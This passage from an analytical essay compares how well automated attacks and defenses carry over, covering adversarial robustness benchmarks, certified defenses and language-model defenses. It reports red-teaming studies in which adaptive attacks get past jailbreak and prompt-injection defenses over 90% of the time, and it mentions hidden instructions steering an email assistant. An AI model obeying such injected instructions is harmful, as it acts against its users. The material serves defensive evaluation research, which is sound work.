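The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods, so it is unclear whether the models tried and scored many candidates, as in the searches on image classifiers, or found the weaknesses more directly by reasoning. The case shows how widely an attack on shared mathematics can apply, but it isn't yet evidence about searches against a benchmark.

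A weakness that reaches every system may still break only some of them. Suppose an invented attack makes finding a key about a million times ($2^{20}$ times) faster. Take 10,000 processors that each test a billion keys per second:

| Keys to try before the attack | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{80}$ | 3,800 years | 32 hours |
| $2^{128}$ | $10^{18}$ years | $10^{12}$ years |

Both rows have the same speedup, but only the system with the shorter keys is in danger. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their findings are not an immediate threat to the public, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) takes this as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent. The statement doesn't name the affected methods or give the size of any speedup, so outsiders can't tell from it which systems are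 in danger.

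## Do attacks carry over better than defenses?

Attack algorithms found on one image classifier mostly kept their advantage on others, and the safety training methods that Anthropic's agents found in August also worked on new benchmarks. But people will try to defeat a defense once it is in use, and an attack has no such opponent until defenders respond. This suggests an argument that attacks found by search should carry over better:

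1. A method found by search keeps its gain where later problems resemble the tuning problems.
2. An attacker can rerun an attack algorithm on each new target and adjust it, and needs to succeed only once.
3. A published defense meets inputs chosen by someone who has studied it, so they don't resemble its tuning problems.
4. Therefore a defense's benchmark score should overstate its later strength by more than an attack's score does.

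The point about resemblance fits the evidence from solvers and packing rules, whose gains were reliable within a family of problems but often disappeared outside it. The other steps depend on how attackers and defenders behave.

A defense can fail even if it wasn't overtuned. Even if a filter does block 99.9% of harmful prompts on average, a persistent attacker will find one that it misses, just as a long search finds a rare loophole in a benchmark.

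### What happened to published defenses

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defenses of image classifiers from a single conference. Its attacks defeated six completely and one partly. These seven had stopped standard attacks by disrupting the signal those attacks follow, but left the classifiers' weak spots in place. A version of adversarial training by Aleksander Madry and colleagues held up, and their classifier still labeled 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

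Developers responded by testing their defenses against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost none did so in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet Tramèr's group broke 13 defenses by hand, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the standard AutoAttack test in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and ran it with the same settings on all 49 defended classifiers they tested. In 48 cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported. The median drop was about 4 percentage points, but 13 classifiers lost more than 10 points and eight lost more than 30.

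The drops were far larger for language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defenses, but most of the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant filter they tested, still let 71% of attacks through.

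The difference between 4 points and 90 probably comes from how the defenses were originally tested. Image researchers had usually run some search for harmful inputs against their own classifier before reporting its accuracy. Developers of language-model defenses often tested them with a fixed list of old prompts or a general-purpose attack run on a small budget.

Running a new search against a defense seems to matter more than knowing how the defense works, at least in the one case where Nasr and colleagues compared the two. Their search succeeded against a defense called MELON 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

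These results also show attacks failing to carry over. The old attacks in a fixed benchmark succeed against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the argument's, that a search someone can rerun beats a defense that stays fixed. The 2% may be about right for attackers who only copy published prompts. Nasr and colleagues likewise consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

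### Defenses found by search

Few defenses have come from automated search, and their record is mixed. Nasr's group attacked 12 defenses, including RPO, a protective prompt that a search had optimized against known and automatically generated attacks. New attacks got past RPO 96% to 98% of the time.

The longest record concerns network designs for image classifiers. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) searched for designs that resist attacks on CIFAR-10 when combined with adversarial training. One design, RobNet-large-v2, labeled 50.3% of images correctly under the paper's strongest attack, compared with 46.9% for WRN-28-10, an ordinary network of similar size. A smaller design, RobNet-free, beat the ordinary ResNet-50 by 7.2 points on CIFAR-10. When the same design was retrained on other datasets, its lead was 8.4 points on house numbers but only 1.5 on CIFAR-100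 and 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, later trained several searched designs in one shared setup, at similar computing cost, and tested them with AutoAttack:

| Network | Origin | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | Ordinary design | 51.7% | 25.3% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | Search | 47.5% | 23.7% |
| RACL | Search | 51.4% | 25.7% |
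| AdvRush | Search | 52.9% | 25.3% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | Designed by Huang's team | 54.4% | 26.8% |

RobNet's advantage had become a deficit of about 4 points. The order also reversed under a weaker attack that both teams had used, so a stronger attack was not the main reason. Under that weaker attack, the new training setup improved the ordinary network by 8.8 points and RobNet by only 2.3. RobNet's original gain apparently depended on a training method that suited the ordinary network poorly, which made the baseline weak.

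*Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures* (2020) reported that RACL was more robust than other searched designs. In the shared setup, RACL beat RobNet, but it was no better than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Huang's team had an interest in this comparison, in which their own design came first.

Choosing a better network design may do little to improve robustness. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, trained all 6,466 distinct networks in a standard search space. On CIFAR-10, random search found networks with 47.1% accuracy under a strong attack, the best search method reached 48.1%, and the best network in the whole space scored 48.2%. Searching only for accuracy without attacks still found networks that reached 47.8% under attack. Designs ranked similarly on all three datasets they used, so the small gain should at least carry over to new images.

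But larger datasets can change the conclusions. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that a component earlier researchers had called harmful on CIFAR-10 improved robustness on ImageNet. The design rules they worked out on ImageNet also helped on the smaller datasets, by 1 to 3 points.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, shows how such gains hold up later. It lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. As of April 2026, its CIFAR-10 list includes none of the three searched designs in the table above. It does include a network that follows Peng's rules, which scores 0.4 points higher than an ordinary network trained with the same amount of synthetic data.

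The clearest case of a gain that existed only against the fixed attack is MeanSparse, a component that people designed to add to an already trained classifier. This table compares classifiers with and without it, using the CIFAR-10 list and RobustBench's separate list for CIFAR-100:

| Original classifier | Gain against AutoAttack | Gain against the best known attacks | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
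| CIFAR-10, 73.71% robust | 1.57 points | −0.61 points | −39% |
| CIFAR-10, 71.07% robust | 1.01 | −2.13 | −211% |
| CIFAR-100, 42.67% robust | 2.11 | −0.41 | −19% |

In all three cases, an attack adapted to MeanSparse left the classifier slightly weaker than it had been without MeanSparse. But the first classifier still gets 73.1% of images right under attack, so it kept nearly all of its original protection.

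Such large corrections are rare on this list. Of its 98 defended classifiers, only four have a best known result more than one point below their AutoAttack result. This is evidence that defenses don't fail as a rule, though some of the 98 may never have been tested against an attack designed for them. *RobustBench* invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, so that developers don't design defenses that resist only AutoAttack.

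### What attackers can do in practice

Attackers outside the laboratory may not be able to rerun a search so easily. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't see the internal calculations of a network intrusion detection model or query it freely. The paper also cites researchers who found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using the gradient-based methods common in research.

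*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and finds that many pose less risk than they seem to. Some would not have achieved a realistic attacker's goals, and academics carried out others without malicious intent.

Searching for an attack doesn't require access to a model's internals, though. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one, much like the simple loops used to tune solvers. People in Nasr's study, who had limited information about the system, also broke every defense they attacked.

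The number of attempts is a more serious limit. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the operator detects and blocks the attacker after 1% of failed attempts. With $p$ for the chance of success and $q$ for the chance of detection after a failure, the attacker's overall chance is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)q} = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%.$$

Without detection, the attacker could keep trying until one attempt succeeded. Nasr and colleagues mention a well-known attack algorithm that makes 256,000 queries to produce one short input, so an operator would have many chances to notice it. They assumed attackers had plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break. Their success rates therefore apply to well-equipped attackers and may be far higher than most attackers will achieve.

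Attackers can avoid detection by searching on a private copy. If anyone can download the target model, attackers have full access and unlimited attempts. Otherwise, they have to search on another model and send the finished input to the target, and fixed inputs carry over much less reliably than algorithms.

An attacker may also need more than one success. Someone who jailbreaks a model may want only a single answer, but an intruder in a company's network may have to take ten steps without being noticed. If the chance of going unnoticed is 80% at each step, the chance of completing all ten unnoticed is 11%.

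### How defenders can respond

Defenders decide what the system can do. If an email assistant can't make payments without a person's approval, a hidden instruction in a message can't make it send money by itself, even if the model tries to follow it. The 2023 review of real-world attacks recommends this kind of protection and describes changes in system design that would have reduced the risk in the cases it examines.

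Defenders can also keep retraining. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attacks are especially impractical when the detector keeps changing. Retraining should work well against fixed inputs, but it helps less against an algorithm that an attacker can run again. Nasr's group tested three defenses that had been trained on collections of existing attacks and defeated all of them.

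A stronger response is to run the attacker's search before release and train on what it finds. Adversarial training does this at every training step, searching for new attacks against the current version of the model. It has held up well on images. Madry's classifier originally had 47.0% accuracy under attack, AutoAttack lowered that to 44.0% in 2020, and RobustBench still lists 44.0%.

However, the search used in training has to be strong. Tramèr and colleagues found that some defenses combining adversarial training with another idea were less robust than adversarial training alone, and they attribute this to weak attacks during training. Training against an attacker that learns its own strategy has added little so far. On RobustBench, one such method scores 57.6%, half a point more than ordinary adversarial training with the same type of network and no extra data.

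This approach has worked less well for language models. Data Sentinel trained a detector of injected instructions against attacks meant to evade it, and reported that the detector missed almost none. Nasr's group bypassed it in every case they tried. Automated searches also miss attacks that people find. On one subset of tests, the group's search succeeded 69% of the time, while people in a competition with more than 500 participants together succeeded every time.

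### Guarantees that hold against every attack

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change to an input within a stated limit can alter the model's answer, however skilled or knowledgeable the attacker is. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls randomized smoothing the strongest method of this kind.

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and returns the classifier's most common answer. A small change to the image can shift the share of copies that get each answer only slightly, so a large enough majority can't be overturned. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change the majority can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer has a share $p$ above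 one half, a simple form of their result guarantees the answer for every change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a 90% majority, $R$ is about 0.64. Because the program estimates $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee has a small chance of error, which the user can set in advance.

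Cohen and colleagues certified that 49% of ImageNet photos would be correctly labeled under any change with an L2 norm below 0.5. A standard ImageNet photo has about 150,000 pixel values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly moves each value by only a third of one of the 255 brightness steps. AutoAttack tests on ImageNet usually let every value change by up to four steps, which allows an L2 norm of about 6.1, or 12 times the certified limit.

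*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that defeats certified defenses by making changes that exceed the stated limit but are still hard to see. The proofs cover only changes within that limit, so the attack doesn't contradict them.

Within their limits, the guarantees closely predict the results of attacks. One certified classifier on RobustBench, which uses a different method of proof, has a proven accuracy of 32.2% and a measured accuracy under attack of 32.6%. But it classifies only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly, whereas Madry's uncertified classifier gets 87.1% right and is also more accurate under attack.

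Smoothing also has drawbacks. It is slow to classify each image, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A useful limit on changes to the input is also hard to define for language models, because a harmful request can keep its meaning when every word changes.

### Predictions

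Because attacks and defenses each come in several kinds, a single prediction for all of them would be misleading. The thresholds here are judgment calls, set so that a study of about ten new cases could refute each prediction:

| | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack algorithms, rerun on new models with the same access | They keep at least half their gain over the best existing attack | A median retained gain below 50% on models where the existing attack leaves room for improvement |
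| Fixed attack inputs | On separately trained models, they succeed at least 10 points less often than newly computed inputs | A smaller gap on most models that new inputs can break |
| Language-model defenses tested only on fixed benchmarks | Attack success rises from under 10% to over 50% when well-equipped attackers study the defense | Success staying below 50% for most such defenses |
| Image defenses searched against a searching attacker | They lose less than 10 points to later attacks of the kind used in the search, and more to other kinds | Larger losses to the same kind for most defenses, or equal losses to other kinds |
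| Certified defenses | They lose nothing within the stated limit, apart from the allowed error rate | Changes within the limit that alter certified answers more often than that rate allows |

The prediction for image defenses differs by kind of attack because, as Athalye and colleagues note, training against one type of small change gives only limited protection against others. This prediction doesn't extend to language models, since RPO and Data Sentinel were both built using automated attacks and both failed. The prediction for certified defenses could be wrong only if the proof or the program contained an error.

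AI-found defenses should carry over about as well as other defenses tested the same way. Anthropic's August fixes for jailbreaks and prompt injection were tested on a withheld benchmark and in short audit conversations, but the study reported no long search for inputs that would defeat each fix. Their gains should therefore shrink considerably once someone runs such a search.

None of these studies directly tests the argument's conclusion, because each measures either how much defenses lose or how well attacks carry over, but not both. To test it directly, researchers could freeze a set of attack algorithms and a set of defenses on the same day. A year later, they would run the old attacks on new defenses and new attacks on the old defenses, then compare how much of its gain each old set kept. If the old defenses kept as much of their gain as the old attacks did, the conclusion would be wrong.
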